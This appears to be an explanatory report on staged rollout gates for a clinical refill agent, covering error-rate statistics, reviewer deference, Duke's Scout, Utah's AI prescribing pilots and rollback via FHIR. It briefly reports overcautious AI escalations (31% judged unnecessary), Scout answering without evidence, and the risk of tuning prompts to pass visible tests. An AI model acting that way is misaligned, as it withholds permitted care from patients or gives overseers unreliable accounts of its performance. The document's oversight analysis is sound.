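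GitHub recommends the staged step when the main doubt is about the workflow's judgment, and the shadow step when the doubt is about how it writes changes, including duplicate and simultaneous ones. The refill agent needs both steps because a correct decision can still produce two prescriptions. Patients don't reply to messages in either step, so the clinic will see some behavior for the first time when the agent goes live.

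The same guidance advises teams to save each prediction when the workflow makes it and to record who made any later correction. A correction doesn't always mean that the agent was wrong. If the agent renews lisinopril and a doctor replaces it two days later because the patient has developed a cough, the renewal may have been reasonable at the time.

*Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) notes that none of the main reporting guidelines for medical AI yet fully covers an agent's tools, its permissions or the record of its steps. Published studies may therefore leave out much of this information. A hospital should ask the vendor which tools were real during a silent trial and which were stand-ins.

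### How many clean cases are enough?

Suppose the agent makes a serious error, one that could injure a patient, with probability *p* on each request, and that errors occur independently. The chance of seeing none in *n* requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 cases with no serious errors, the clinic can be 95% confident that the serious error rate is below 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such cases. The refill agent gets 200 requests a day, so that would take 15 working days if clinicians review every request. A rate of 1 in 1,000 would still mean about one serious error a week. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases with no serious errors, or 150 working days.

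A good agent can easily fail this test. If its true rate of serious errors is 1 in 3,000, a third of the maximum allowed, it has only a 37% chance of getting through 3,000 requests without one. The clinic could instead extend the test to about 4,750 requests and allow one serious error. That gives the same confidence, and the same agent would pass 53% of the time.

The clinic has to choose between these rules before the test starts. If it plans for 3,000 clean cases, sees one error and then extends the test to 4,750, an agent whose true error rate is 1 in 1,000 has nearly an 8% chance of passing instead of 5%. The difference is small after one extension, but it grows if managers keep extending the test until the agent passes.

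Subgroups need far more time. If 20 of the 200 daily requests are for lisinopril, the 15 days include only 300 of them, and the bound for that drug is 1%. Lowering it to 1 in 1,000 would take 150 working days. The requests that matter most, those staff ought to refuse, are also few. If they make up 3% of the total, 3,000 requests contain only about 90 chances to approve something dangerous. Even with no mistakes on those 90, the agent could be wrong on up to 3% of requests that should be refused.

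Few clinics can wait that long for every group, so they have to use past records to test the agent on rare groups and keep it away from groups they can't test. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* requires researchers to check subgroups during the silent stage and to document stress tests, such as tests on scans distorted by metal, before they go further. A stress test for the refill agent could use a chart with two conflicting medication lists.

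The formula also holds only if future cases resemble the test cases. If a laboratory changes its potassium format in October, three thousand clean cases from September don't show that the agent can handle the new format, so the triggers in the previous section have to stay on at every stage.

### Reviewers who approve too readily

All of these numbers assume that reviewers notice every serious error. If they miss half, an agent with a rate of 1 in 1,000 appears to have a rate of 1 in 2,000, and the clinic needs about 6,000 clean cases, or 30 working days. In general, the number needed is

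*n* ≈ 3 / (*p* × share of errors that reviewers catch)

The clinic can estimate that share by planting errors. If it adds 40 bad drafts to the approval queue over several weeks and reviewers catch 20, the estimate is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from 34% to 66%. At the low end, the clinic would need about 8,900 clean cases. Planted drafts should concern fictitious patients, and the gateway should block any that reviewers approve. The drafts also have to resemble the agent's own mistakes, because reviewers who catch an absurd dose may still miss an out-of-date blood test.

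Light editing doesn't prove accuracy, for the same reason a low override rate doesn't. Reviewers can also be wrong when they disagree with the AI. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI extracted hospital quality measures from charts, and human error accounted for nearly half of the discrepancies between the AI and the staff. A second clinician should therefore judge each disagreement without knowing which answer came from the agent.

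The agreement rate, the share of the agent's decisions that a reviewing clinician would also have made, can also hide wrong approvals. If clinicians would refuse 3% of requests, an agent that approves everything agrees with them 97% of the time but approves every request they would have refused. A gate should therefore count wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately.

The approval stage can be checked against the silent trial, when staff made decisions without seeing the agent's answers. Suppose staff disagreed with the agent on 4% of requests during the silent trial but reject only 0.5% of drafts from the same version during the approval stage. They may be deferring to the drafts, or the agent may have been right in many of the earlier disagreements and its drafts now prevent staff errors. Judging a sample of the silent-trial disagreements would show which explanation is more likely.

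A clinic can also keep collecting independent decisions after the silent trial ends. *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) describes a test at Singapore General Hospital with five nurses and five junior doctors. They could ask the chatbot a question only after finalizing their own decision, and then recorded whether its advice matched the decisions they had made with a senior doctor. The refill clinic could do this for one draft in 20, hiding it until the nurse has recorded a decision. At ten requests a day this takes little time, and it prevents the nurse from approving those drafts by reflex.

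### Writing the gates

A complete gate names a measure, a threshold, the number of cases, the subgroups that must pass separately and a person who decides. The table gives one possible set for the refill agent. The thresholds are illustrative, and a clinic with sicker patients might want stricter ones.

| Gate into | Measure and threshold | Cases | Subgroups | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | No dangerous renewal | 500 past requests, including 100 that staff rightly refused | Each drug group, kidney disease, pregnancy | Clinic pharmacist |
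| Drafts for approval | No serious error, as judged by clinicians who haven't seen the agent's answer | 3,000 live requests | At least 300 for each drug group | Clinic pharmacist |
| Action with full review | No serious error in the original drafts, and reviewers catch at least 36 of 40 planted errors | 3,330 drafts | The same, plus patients who write in another language | Medical director |
| Action with sampled review | No serious error in renewals sent, and staff review each one within an hour | 3,330 renewals | The same | Medical director |

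The figure of 3,330 allows for reviewers who miss one error in ten. At 200 requests a day, the three live tests take 15, 17 and 17 working days, or about ten weeks if nothing goes wrong. At one minute each, the reviews take about 160 hours of clinicians' time.

The owner should be someone who doesn't benefit if the agent advances, which usually rules out the manager who has budgeted for the savings. Each gate also needs a rule for stopping early. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends limited rollouts with stopping criteria set in advance wherever a language model directly influences what users do. Utah has set numerical thresholds for its prescription-renewal pilots, which the next section covers.

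### What hospitals have published

The most detailed account comes from Duke Health in North Carolina, which built a tool called Scout. Scout searches one patient's chart in several steps and answers questions with citations. It can't place orders or message anyone, so Duke's experience applies only to the early stages.

*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes four stages in the rollout of Scout, the search tool: a randomized trial in seven specialties from September to December 2025, a limited launch that overlapped with the trial, a security review from January to April 2026, and access for 8,306 accounts from July 9. In the trial, Scout cut the time to complete a task by 37.6%, and its answers were no less accurate. The sequence was not strict, because the researchers defined the stages afterward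 and the number of users kept growing during the security review.

Duke set requirements for using and sharing reusable prompts, which it calls SmartTasks. An individual who checks every answer can use one without further evidence. Sharing it with up to about five people requires success rates above 85% for accuracy, completeness and relevance on at least five patient cases. For about six to 20 people, a local team must evaluate at least 30 runs, including for safety, and submit the results for central review. General release requires governance approval and continuing automated checks. By August 2026, users had saved 752 SmartTasks, two of which had reached general release.

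Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated these thresholds. Meeting them is also weak evidence of a low failure rate. If each case either passes or fails, five passes out of five are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, and 30 out of 30 with a rate of nearly 10%. That may be acceptable for a summary whose user can click through to the source, but it would be far too weak for an agent that sends prescriptions.

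Duke also found two defects after the trial had gone well. A manual review of 187 of Scout's claims had found no fabrications, though by the same formula the true rate could still be as high as 1.6%. In May 2026, testers found that part of the search could fail midway and leave Scout to answer without evidence. The software's check for evidence ran too early to catch this, so Duke moved it to just before the final answer.

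The other defect was in a task that summarized hospital stays, where the model sometimes misread doses described in prose and added them up wrongly. The totals looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the error. Clinicians caught it before the task reached patients' charts, and Duke prohibited dose calculations, first in that task and eventually throughout Scout. If general office staff check the refill agent's drafts, a clinic could record 3,000 "clean" cases and still have missed errors of this kind.

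*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, introduced its AI in successive versions. Penda began with decision trees that gave clinicians reminders, but these couldn't handle the variety of patients. It then tried an early language-model assistant. Care improved in some respects, but Penda saw that the tool needed to raise concerns at key moments without swamping clinicians with alerts, and that it had to persuade more clinicians to use it. Penda developed the next version, AI Consult, to address these problems. The product's design changed between versions but its permissions did not, and clinicians still made the decisions.

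*A Field Guide to Deploying AI Agents in Clinical Practice* (Gallifant, Kellogg and colleagues, 2025) is based on Mass General Brigham's experience. Kellogg told MIT Sloan that the hardest work is transforming the organization, not deploying the model or writing smarter algorithms. The clinic's calculations support this view, since 160 hours of review is a staffing problem that no improvement to the model would remove.

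### Changes that send an agent back

The evidence from each stage applies to the version the clinic tested, and a changed version can perform differently. Shah and colleagues tested seven versions of their chart-writing agent on 823 cases, scoring each note against criteria that clinicians had written for that case. The first four versions, which differed in prompts and software structure, had median scores of 83–84%. The fifth used newer language models and scored 95%.

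That change was an improvement, but a supplier's next update could make an agent worse. The scores also cover treatment plans poorly, including medication changes, because clinicians found them hard to turn into criteria. These decisions matter most for an agent like the refill agent. Several of the paper's authors work for Canvas Medical, the company behind the agent.

When an agent changes, a practical compromise is for the clinic to match the retest to what changed. Restarting from the beginning every time would be safe, but the silent trial and the drafting stage together take 32 working days, so an agent that its supplier updates every month would never get to act. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* cites a proposal to let models change during a trial, under the trial's own oversight and with continuous monitoring.

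| Change | Where the agent restarts |
|---|---|
| New wording in a standard message | Tests on past records |
| Prompt edit that alters a renewal rule | Tests on past records, then drafts |
| New model version | Tests on past records, a short silent trial, then drafts |
| New source of data | Silent trial |
| New action, such as canceling a prescription | Silent trial with a stand-in, for that action only |
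| New clinic or group of patients | Silent trial, for those patients only |

If the supplier keeps the old model available, the old version can keep working while the new one runs silently beside it, and the clinic can compare the two on the same requests. Suppose the clinic has saved 3,000 requests that clinicians have already reviewed. If the new version makes the same decision on 2,940, clinicians need to look at only the other 60, which takes an hour or two instead of 50 hours. This works only if the clinic also saved everything the agent's tools returned at the time, because the charts have changed since.

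A model can also give different answers to the same request. Shah and colleagues generated ten notes per case for each version, five with OpenAI's models and five with Anthropic's. The clinic could run each saved request several times to check whether the agent is consistent, but ten runs of one request still count as one case in the 3/*n* formula.

Retesting costs much less than building the test. Shah and colleagues spent 919 hours of clinicians' time, mostly writing the criteria, and then about $3,600 on computing for each version. Staff should add cases as they find new faults. Duke now runs two tests before every release to confirm that Scout can't answer without evidence. The clinic should also hide some cases from whoever edits the prompt, because an editor who can see every case may get the agent to pass those cases without correcting its broader faults.

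## What have Utah's prescription-renewal pilots shown about staged gates?

Utah lets a few companies use AI to renew real patients' prescriptions in stages, and it does not enforce some of its licensing rules while they do. The first was Doctronic, a telehealth company whose AI interviews patients through a website. Its pilot began around the start of 2026. In October a doctor still had to approve every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The results so far therefore cover only the stage in which a clinician signs what the AI drafts, but the pilots do show how a state writes gates and how hard the results are to interpret.

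### The Doctronic agreement

Utah's AI policy office, its Division of Professional Licensing and Doctronic signed a 12-month agreement on October 23 and 24, 2025. OPEN MINDS's *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* reports that the office announced it on January 6, 2026. The signed text is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). Under the agreement, the division won't act against Doctronic for letting software authorize prescription renewals, or against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber. Patients keep their right to sue.

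A patient first proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The AI checks the drug against records from Surescripts, a national prescription network, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent health changes. If the answers fit its guidelines, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician. It can't prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The patient can ask for a human at any point.

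Doctronic's list of permitted drugs has 192 entries, from vitamin E to blood thinners. The list includes lisinopril, which Doctronic's AI, unlike the hypothetical refill agent, can renew without seeing the patient's chart. It asks whether the patient has had the appropriate blood tests, and a patient can truthfully answer yes without knowing that their potassium was high.

The agreement sets out three phases:

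| Phase | Cases | Physician review | Measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Before the prescription goes out | AI approval rate, agreement with physicians, technical success |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Of every decision, afterward | How often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
| Three | Everyone after that | Of 5–10% of renewals each month | Patient satisfaction, time to renewal |

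These measures have no passing thresholds. Doctronic must report how often physicians agree with its AI, but its regulatory agreement sets no minimum rate for leaving Phase One. Read literally, the agreement means the AI moves to Phase Two after 250 patients, whatever the result. The Utah Department of Commerce's later *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) is stricter, stating that the company must demonstrate "consistent safety" before Phase Two begins. That is better than automatic promotion, but the company and its critics still have to guess what would count as consistent.

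Phase Two has a similar gap. The officials expect a clinician to review each renewal "soon after" it goes out, but neither document sets a deadline, and a patient could collect the drug the same day.

Each month, Doctronic must report how many renewals its AI accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed with each kind of decision, and any complaints. It must also report any harm it learns of. The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, but it has no separate power to suspend the pilot. It might be able to pause the pilot by ordering extra safeguards, which Doctronic must follow. Ending the agreement would remove Doctronic's legal protection from enforcement once it received notice, but in either case its own staff would have to switch off the software.

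### Two hundred and fifty of what?

News reports have given conflicting descriptions of the first phase. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which relied on Politico, reported in January that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. Under the signed agreement, the phase covers 250 patients in total, and physicians review every renewal decision for those patients. Someone who renews three drugs counts once. The confusion may have grown because the limit in Utah's later agreement with another company, Legion Health, is 250 requests.

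Doctronic's list sorts its drugs into nine classes, so a count of 250 in each would require 2,250 reviews. With only 250 patients in total, some classes may barely appear. Five of the 192 entries are drugs that prevent blood clots. If each patient asked for one drug and requests were spread evenly over the list, physicians would see six or seven requests for those five drugs before the phase ended. Real requests won't be even, because far more people take blood-pressure drugs than most of the others, and the agreement doesn't guarantee a minimum number of reviews for the riskier drugs.

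### The first five months

Utah has published results from the pilot's first five months, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarizes. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before deciding on the rest. They considered 31% of the escalations overcautious. Scaled to 1,000 requests, the percentages look like this:

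| AI's decision | Requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | 655 | 65, wanting more information |
| Escalate | 280 | 193 | 87, finding it unnecessary |

An unnecessary escalation takes some of a physician's time and makes the patient wait briefly, and the state's data sheet called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. The 65 contested renewals are more serious. If the AI had performed the same way in Phase Two, all of them would have gone to a pharmacy before a physician could ask for the missing result. Many would probably have been harmless, because the missing blood tests might not have shown anything dangerous.

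The precision of the 91% agreement rate depends on the number of cases, which Origo describes only as limited. If there had been 250 requests, the AI would have recommended about 180 renewals and physicians would have questioned about 16 of them, giving a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 95% for agreement. With 2,500 requests, the interval would be about three times narrower.

The reviewing physicians were also Doctronic's own. The agreement sends escalated cases to the company's physicians and describes the doctors who report on trends as "in-house". These doctors had a professional duty to be honest, and their 9% objection rate suggests they may well have been strict. But their employer wants the pilot to advance, and the results would be more convincing if outside clinicians had judged a sample without seeing the AI's answer.

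Doctronic's earlier proposal to the state cited a study in which the AI's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of cases, and its leading diagnosis matched theirs in 81%. The study covered 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, not renewals, and both of Doctronic's co-founders were among its authors. Because the tasks differ, the 91% doesn't refute the 99.2%, but it does show why a regulator shouldn't accept a result from one task as evidence that an agent is ready for another.

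About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians on a published risk scale, and none exceeded "minor-to-moderate". These results are reassuring but weak evidence of safety, because a physician approved everything that went out. An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the state judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The state had no robust evidence yet that patients benefited.

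### Legion Health's pass marks

Utah's agreement with Legion Health covers a narrower group of drugs, maintenance psychiatric medications such as antidepressants. It excludes controlled substances, benzodiazepines and antipsychotics. The AI must escalate immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or a severe side effect. A summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gives the thresholds that the Doctronic agreement lacks. A physician reviews the first 250 requests before anything goes to the pharmacy, and the AI's decisions must match the physician's more than 98% of the time. The next 1,000 are reviewed afterward, and the match rate must exceed 99%. After that, random samples are reviewed monthly.

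Exceeding 98% of 250 means at least 246 agreements, so the AI can have at most four disagreements. If it disagrees with physicians at a true rate *p*, and cases are independent, its chance of passing is the sum of the chances of zero to four disagreements:

P(pass) = Σ C(250, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, for *k* = 0 to 4

The second gate works the same way, with at most nine disagreements in 1,000.

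| True disagreement rate | Chance of passing the first gate | Chance of passing the second gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | 0.5% |
| 4% | 3% | Almost none |

An AI with a 4% disagreement rate would usually fail the first gate. One with a 2% rate, which is still too high for the standard the gate is meant to enforce, would pass about half the time. If a company could retry after failing, that AI would pass within two attempts more than two-thirds of the time, so the rule on retries matters almost as much as the threshold.

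The second gate is much more discriminating, but the prescriptions have gone out by the time it produces a result. An AI with a 2% disagreement rate would send about 20 renewals that a physician would have questioned. Legion would know before finishing the 1,000 requests that the AI had failed, because the tenth disagreement is enough to fail it and would come after about 500 requests on average. The state could require the AI to return to advance review at that point, which would halve the number of contested renewals, provided physicians kept up with the reviews.

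If physicians had kept questioning 9% of its recommendations, Doctronic's AI would almost certainly have failed Legion's first gate. The comparison is rough, because the two companies handle different drugs and may not count disagreements the same way. Still, a patient might reasonably wonder why Doctronic's agreement has no numerical threshold when its AI covers more drugs than Legion's, including blood thinners.

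### What agreement does not measure

A physician who agrees with the AI may be missing the same facts. In the Doctronic pilot, physicians used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether renewal was appropriate. If a patient's potassium has risen to a dangerous level, but neither the AI nor the reviewer sees the result in the regular doctor's records, both may approve the lisinopril and the pilot would record an agreement. Better reviewers wouldn't solve this without the patient's chart.

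The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated May 6, acknowledges that Surescripts data may lack recent test results, new diagnoses and notes showing that a doctor has stopped a drug. The office considered requiring access to the patient's chart unless the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment. It instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to choose either option and record their reasons if they refuse both.

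The memorandum makes a fair argument for this. Emergency doctors and telehealth services often prescribe without a full chart, and Utah pharmacists can already give some emergency refills from their own records. It cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict rule could shut out people who have the most trouble getting a renewal. But it also concedes that missing test results matter most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats. A pharmacist's emergency refill is also meant to cover a short gap, while Doctronic can renew a drug for 90 days.

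The office bases its confidence partly on the claim that the drug list excludes medicines needing routine laboratory monitoring, but the list seems to contradict this. It includes metformin, for which the memorandum itself describes kidney function as relevant, and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors adjust using blood tests. The memorandum also proposes mandatory blood tests for patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic that was on the list.

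An agreement rate also needs a human baseline. If two physicians reviewing the same requests would disagree on 3% of them, an AI that agreed with a physician as often as a second physician would have only a 13% chance of passing Legion's first gate. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since addressed this in its guidance for companies, *Regulatory Relief Process*. The office expects quarterly public reports to compare the AI's disagreements with a measured rate of disagreement between humans, and to give the date of each move to a new phase and the results that justified it.

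Finally, an agreement rate counts trivial and dangerous disagreements equally, and it measures only the decision, not whether the patient took the drug or ended up in the hospital. Doctronic's risk ratings help with the first problem. The second requires following up with patients, and the state has scheduled most outcome measures for later phases.

### The call to suspend the pilot

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately, pending further discussion. They argued that every refill requires clinical judgment about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without it can stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also objected to learning of the agreement only after the system was live. The state had time to consult them, since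 more than ten weeks passed between the signing of the agreement and the public announcement.

Officials refused the next day. They replied that the pilot was already operating at the standard of care because a licensed physician was reviewing every decision. They said medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and they claimed "absolute authority" to modify or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also pointed out that the board's role was advisory and objected to its writing the letter outside a public meeting. Doctronic told reporters it was following the process as designed, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*.

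The state's main argument for refusing a suspension, that physicians reviewed every renewal, was reasonable in April, although those physicians had no guarantee of seeing the chart. The argument will no longer apply once Phase Two begins, because renewals will then reach the pharmacy without a physician reviewing them first. The threat to cancel if the AI misses its benchmarks is also hard to assess, since the agreement never gave those benchmarks values. The board might have achieved more by asking for a numerical threshold for entering Phase Two than by asking for a halt to a phase in which physicians sign everything.

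According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford wrote in a *JAMA Health Forum* commentary that the contract is unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injures a patient. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a tool after approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

The May memorandum supports her first point. Doctronic had told the public that it carried malpractice insurance holding its AI to a physician's standard, but its terms of service denied any liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and exempting the pilot from the cap.

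Criticism from members of the medical and pharmacy boards also led the office to propose new drug limits. It proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Patients on certain blood thinners would have to answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a physician at about day 90. Doctronic's AI would no longer be able to renew short courses of steroids by itself. These changes respond to the clinical concerns in the board's letter, but they came four months after launch and were still proposals in May.

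Utah is the regulator most likely to act on any of this. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the federal Food and Drug Administration had signaled it didn't plan to intervene.

### The October 2026 expansion

On October 5, Utah announced three more clinical pilots. August AI will renew existing prescriptions for long-term conditions, starting with about 148 drugs. Expect Fitness will draft exercise plans for pelvic-floor disorders. Nolla Health goes furthest, because its AI can write a patient's first prescription for acne, though only for treatments applied to the skin. The state also signed framework agreements with Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health that let their departments propose their own pilots.

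Some of the new terms seem to draw on lessons from Doctronic. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the August AI pilot groups drugs by risk and has clearer liability terms, better links to health records and third-party evaluation. The state also announced a network of outside evaluators to assess whether products meet its standards. In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), the office's director says the aim is to bring in more stakeholders and expertise. The board had earlier complained that nobody had asked for its views.

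In Nolla's pilot, two physicians first review every prescription, according to *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (November 2, 2026), an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight. To advance, the AI needs at least 95% agreement and must not miss any "hard stops", cases it should have escalated because the patient doesn't qualify for the drug.

| Pilot | Reviewed before sending | Gate to the next phase | Later review |
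|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 patients | No number in the agreement | 1,000 patients, then 5–10% a month |
| Legion | 250 requests | Above 98% agreement | 1,000 requests with above 99% agreement, then monthly samples |
| Nolla | At least 100 patients | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops | Every case, then at least 10% |

The minimum of 100 patients over four weeks comes from The Western Journal's *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already*. If each patient has one prescription, an AI with a true disagreement rate of 5% would pass the agreement test 62% of the time, and one with a rate of 10% would pass 6% of the time. A lower standard is defensible for acne creams because they can do less harm than a blood thinner.

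The rule on hard stops improves on a bare agreement rate, but how well it tests the AI depends on how many patients trigger one. If five of the 100 patients should be escalated, an AI that misses a fifth of such cases still has a 33% chance of catching all five. Nolla could test this properly by adding invented patients who should be refused.

Doctronic's original 12-month term ended in late October 2026. The agreement allows one extension of up to a year, which the company had to request at least 30 days before the term ended. It is unclear whether Utah granted an extension, or whether Doctronic has left Phase One since October. If Utah didn't grant one, the company's AI has lost its protection from state enforcement and can't lawfully keep authorizing renewals by itself.

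## How are an agent's actions undone, and how does care continue while it is off?

Ending Doctronic's pilot or pressing the refill agent's kill switch would not bring back a prescription that a patient has already collected. After a stop, the clinic has two repairs to make, and people call both a rollback. The first returns the agent to an earlier version, which can take minutes. The second corrects what the agent has already done to charts, prescriptions and patients. This can take days, and software can do only part of it.

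### Restoring the agent

An agent's behavior depends on its language model, prompt, tools, permissions and knowledge sources, such as the clinic's list of drug rules. The clinic should save all five together under one version number. If an engineer restores only last month's prompt, it may include instructions to use a tool that no longer exists, and nobody has tested it with the current versions of the other parts.

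*Statement 36* of an Australian Government standard for AI systems recommends automatic rollback to the last stable version after critical failures that the agency defines in advance. For any other failure, a person decides what to do. The statement also recommends shifting traffic gradually between the old and new versions during an update, so the old one is still running if the new one fails.

Automatic rollback works when the new version caused the fault. It wouldn't help if the laboratory had changed its potassium format, because the old version would misread the results too. After an automatic rollback, the refill agent should therefore be allowed only to draft until somebody has found the cause.

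An exact restoration can also bring back old problems. If the clinic removed the agent's access to controlled drugs in August, restoring the June version could give that access back. The June drug rules may also lack a safety warning issued in July. The clinic should keep the narrower of the old and current permissions, and check the old rules against any changes made since.

The model is the hardest part to restore because the clinic usually has no copy of it. Once the supplier retires a version, the clinic can't go back to it. A contract can require the supplier to give notice before retiring a version, so the clinic has time to test a replacement. A clinic could instead run a model with openly published weights on its own servers and keep that version for as long as it likes, but it would have to maintain the servers, and the model might be less capable.

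### Why the clinic can't restore charts from a backup

If an agent has made bad entries since 09:00, restoring the charts to their 08:59 state would remove them, but it would also erase everything that people have recorded since then, including new allergies, test results and orders. Some of those entries depend on the agent's. For example, a doctor who saw a renewed drug in the chart at 11:00 may have chosen another drug to go with it, a choice that would make no sense without the renewal.

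The chart is also a legal record. If a patient is harmed, investigators will need to know what the doctor saw at 11:00, even if it was wrong. The clinic therefore has to correct the chart by adding to it.

Under the FHIR standard, the server gives an entry a new version number each time a program changes it. If the server keeps the old versions, a program can undo a change by retrieving the earlier contents and writing them back as a new version. FHIR doesn't require servers to keep old versions, so the clinic should check that its own does. Undoing an agent's change can also erase later edits. If the agent created version 7 of a drug entry and a doctor then changed the dose, creating version 8, restoring version 6 would erase the doctor's change. To prevent this, a program can tell the server which version it expects to replace. The server then refuses the update if the entry has changed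 since that version, and a person has to resolve the conflict.

FHIR also has a status called "entered-in-error" for information that should never have been in the record, such as a prescription for the wrong patient. The entry stays in the system, marked so that software does not rely on it. A prescription is instead "cancelled" if someone withdrew it before the patient took any doses, and "stopped" if treatment ended early.

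Marking a prescription as an error can mislead the next doctor, because EHR screens may hide entries with that status. The patient may already have taken the drug, a possibility the standard's definition includes, and an emergency doctor would need to know that. The clinic should still mark the prescription as an error, but also add a separate entry stating what the patient took and when.

A FHIR provenance record shows who or what made a change, on whose behalf, and from which sources. If the refill agent attaches one to every chart entry it makes and includes its own version number, the clinic can find all the entries from a faulty version with one search. If the EHR records only that "refill service account" made the change, someone has to use the time of each entry to work out which version made it.

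Other parts of the record need their own corrections:

- **Notes.** A clinician adds a signed and dated amendment, and the original text remains available.
- **Orders.** Discontinuing an order prevents further doses or tests but doesn't reverse the ones that have already happened.
- **Prescriptions.** American prescribing software can send the pharmacy a standard cancellation message, CancelRx, which the pharmacy accepts or refuses. Discontinuing the drug in the chart may not send this message, so staff need to check for the pharmacy's reply.
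- **Messages.** Even if the clinic can remove a message from its patient portal, the patient may have read it. A correction should give a clear instruction, such as "Do not take the tablets you collected today", and a dangerous error calls for a phone call.

### Checkpoints and compensating actions

A compensating action offsets an earlier action that can't be erased, such as canceling a prescription that has already been sent. In the five-plane architecture described earlier, rollback returns the agent to a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state, and then runs a compensating action for each action the agent has taken since. Tallam takes the idea from the "saga" pattern in database engineering, which breaks a long task into steps and pairs each step with an action that offsets it.

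The refill agent first records the renewal in the chart, and the undo step is to mark the entry as an error. It then sends the prescription, and the undo step is to cancel it. If the pharmacy network rejects the prescription, the software marks the chart entry as an error. Any message to the patient should come last, after the pharmacy confirms the prescription, because it's the hardest to take back.

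The software has to save the checkpoint just before each action leaves the system, the last moment when it can be blocked without a further action to compensate for it. The checkpoint includes the content of the call and a unique identifier. An agent rolled back to the moment before it sent a prescription may send it again, and the identifier lets the receiving system reject the duplicate, if that system checks identifiers. Checkpoints take up storage, so Tallam suggests saving only what has changed since the previous one.

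Tallam sorts actions into compensable, partially compensable and non-compensable, and requires explicit permission for the last group. The table applies those categories to the refill agent.

| Action | Category | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| Save a draft | Compensable | Withdraw the draft |
| Record a renewal in the chart | Partially compensable | Mark it as an error, and tell anyone who relied on it |
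| Send a prescription | Partially compensable | Cancel it, if the pharmacy hasn't dispensed the drug |
| Message a patient | Non-compensable | Send a correction or call |
| Open the wrong patient's chart | Non-compensable | Report it to the privacy officer |

These fixed labels don't suit prescriptions, which become harder to undo over time. The clinic can cancel a prescription easily at 10:00, but by 14:00 the patient may have taken the first tablet. If the gateway held each prescription for 30 minutes before sending it, the clinic could always withdraw the last 12 or 13, but that is only a small share of the prescriptions from a fault that lasts all day.

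In Tallam's design, permission to take an action includes permission to reverse it if the condition that justified it stops being true. That is reasonable for a chart entry nobody has used, but it goes too far for prescriptions, because canceling a drug is a clinical decision. A patient whose insulin renewal was based on a faulty check probably still needs insulin. Software could prepare the cancellation, but a clinician should decide whether to send it and what the patient will take instead.

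Tallam calls compensation the area with the largest gap between the design and what current systems can do. It is especially hard when several agents are changing the same data, since undoing one agent's work may conflict with another's. Tallam proposes detecting such conflicts, much as FHIR's version check does, but doesn't work out the details.

### Six hours of faulty renewals

Suppose that at 09:00 on a Tuesday, an update leaves the refill agent reading from the clinic's month-old test copy of the EHR while still writing to the live charts and sending real prescriptions. The gateway uses the same setting, so its rule against renewing stopped drugs misses any that were stopped after the copy was made. At 15:00 a pharmacist calls about a drug that the patient's doctor stopped two weeks ago, and a nurse presses the kill switch. By then the agent has approved about 150 renewals. The numbers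 that follow are invented to show the method.

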